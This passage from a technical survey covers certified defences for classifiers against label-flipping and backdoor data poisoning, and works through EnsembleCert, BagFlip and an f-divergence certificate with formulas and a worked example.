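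The programme can also find the worst label flips for many test inputs at once. Sabanayagam and colleagues tried this on a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML, with 20 labelled papers. Against four flips, certifying each test paper separately guaranteed none of the predictions, while certifying them collectively guaranteed more than 40% for each of the graph networks they plotted. The numbers of flips needed to change different test papers' predictions can't be added up, as they can for separate labels, because one false label can affect many papers. The programme therefore has to search for the set of flips that changes the most predictions overall.

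It needs three yes/no variables for every training label and becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labels, which rules out most photograph collections.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues made this kind of certificate fast enough for CIFAR-10. They found that under sufficiently strong regularisation, each training label has a fixed influence on a test image's score, whatever the other labels are. In a two-class problem, the attacker's best plan is to flip the most influential labels first until the prediction changes. Counting those flips gives the exact budget. With several classes, the exact calculation is much slower, so they replace it with close upper and lower bounds. Label heads wouldn't need that calculation, because each one decides between only two classes.

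Their method EnsembleCert uses these counts in a partition ensemble. Suppose ten base models vote on "dog", eight vote yes, and the ensemble outputs a label with at least five yes votes. To remove the label, the attacker has to change four yes votes. Levine and Feizi's certificate counts one flip per vote, so it certifies three flips. If the four votes that are easiest to change take 12, 15, 18 and 20 flips, the attacker needs 65 flips and EnsembleCert certifies 64. With several classes, finding the combination of votes that takes the fewest flips to change is a knapsack problem, which is quick to solve at this size.

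The largest gains come from ensembles with few parts, as in the CIFAR-10 result with 10 parts. With one regularisation setting on MNIST, the median certificate was 356 flips for 12 parts and 82 for 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set. By this measure, splitting the data can weaken the guarantee if the defender knows how the base models respond to false labels.

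These guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's difference from the infinite case shrinks as its width grows, but a defender would need to know the constants to get a usable number. The defender can avoid this problem by using the kernel classifier itself. The CIFAR-10 results also rely on features learned from unlabelled images, so they assume that the attacker did not change the images.

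Rare labels may be the hardest to protect. If only 150 training images show a toaster, flipping those 150 labels removes every positive example, and no reasonable classifier head would still predict "toaster". The simplest version of the fast certificate also gives every entry equal weight, so the thousands of "no" entries could outweigh the few "yes" entries even without an attack. Lowering the threshold for rare labels would help, and counting the most influential flips works for any fixed threshold.

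### When the attacker also changes the test image

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) gives an example of an ordinary backdoor. An attacker adds a line of code to harmless programs in a malware detector's training data, so the detector learns to associate that line with safe software. The attacker then puts the same line into malware.

A poisoning certificate for the original malware doesn't help, because the detector never receives the original. A certificate for the altered file would show that the poison hadn't changed the prediction for that file, but a detector trained on clean data might also misjudge it. A backdoor certificate has to compare the clean detector's answer on the original file with the poisoned detector's answer on the altered one. For a label set, the certified overlap becomes

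$$r = \min_{D' \in \mathcal{B}(D,e),\; x' \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| L \cap F(D', x') \right|,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains every version of the test image $x$ that the attacker can make, and $F(D', x')$ is the output for $x'$ after training on $D'$.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) show in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels, without altering the training images. An altered test image then triggers the backdoor, so a budget $b_i$ for the unaltered image doesn't cover this attack.

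*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of poisoned training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. The attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete them. The defender trains each base model on a random subsample, adding noise to the images and optionally to the labels, and also adds noise to the test image.

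An attack changes the probability of each noisy training set and test image that a base model might receive. An $f$-divergence measures the distance between the probabilities before and after the attack. Rose and Oprea bound this distance for each kind of noise, average over the possible numbers of poisoned examples in a subsample, and check whether any vote shares within that distance would let the runner-up win. Earlier proofs needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attack.

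Total variation is the simplest of these distances. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any event can change. Suppose the defender draws $s$ examples with repeats from $n$, of which the attacker has altered $e$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker can change each poisoned image by at most $\varepsilon$ and the test image by at most $\varepsilon'$, the total variation is at most

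$$\delta = \sum_{j=0}^{s} \binom{s}{j}\left(\frac{e}{n}\right)^j\left(1-\frac{e}{n}\right)^{s-j} \left[2\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{j\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon'^2}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right].$$

The trigger contributes even when $j = 0$, because a base model that saw no poison still receives the altered test image.

Rose and Oprea certify a single class. Their distance also works with the joint bounds for label sets, though their paper doesn't include this extension. Each base model predicts $k'$ labels, so an attack changes the total probability of any group of labels by at most $k'\delta$, and the probability of any one label by at most $\delta$. The condition for random samples of images then applies with $\delta$ in place of both $\lambda$, the vote share that true labels can lose, and $\gamma$, the share that other labels can gain.

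This example uses the earlier vote shares, 0.50 and 0.30 for the true labels and 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 for the others. Each base model predicts one label and the ensemble outputs three. Suppose the defender draws 100 examples per model and the attacker has altered 1% of the training images, each by at most half a noise standard deviation.

| What the attacker changes | $\delta$ | Overlap, separate bounds | Overlap, joint bounds |
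|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.15 | 1 | 2 |
| Training images and the test image | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |

Without noise, every model that saw a poisoned image would count as lost. Then $\delta$ would be 0.63 for training images alone, and neither bound would guarantee a label at these vote shares. But noise also makes the base models less accurate, so the actual vote shares would depend on how much noise the defender adds.

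In Rose and Oprea's experiments on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, the method certified over 45% of test images with 2% of the training images poisoned. An older method that adds noise to the whole training set without subsampling certified almost nothing beyond 0.5% poisoning. The 45% is less impressive than it looks, since a classifier that always gives the same answer would be right about half the time under any attack. The benefit of limiting the size of each change faded quickly as the limit grew. On MNIST, raising the limit from 1 to 2 gave almost the same certificates as having no limit.

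For multi-label data, the limit on label changes could be set as a number of flipped labels per image. The clean-image backdoor would then be an attack that flips one or two labels per image and leaves the test photograph unaltered.

Adding noise to the labels would be harder. Rose and Oprea found that it helped only on two-class tasks. Each entry of a label set is a two-class task, but most labels are absent from any given image. Flipping every entry of an average COCO image with a probability of 10% would add about 7.7 false labels and keep about 2.6 true ones, so only a quarter of the remaining labels would be correct. Rose and Oprea's framework allows a different flip rate in each direction, so a defender could flip absent labels much less often than present ones, but the certificate would then be weaker against an attacker who adds false labels to the training images.
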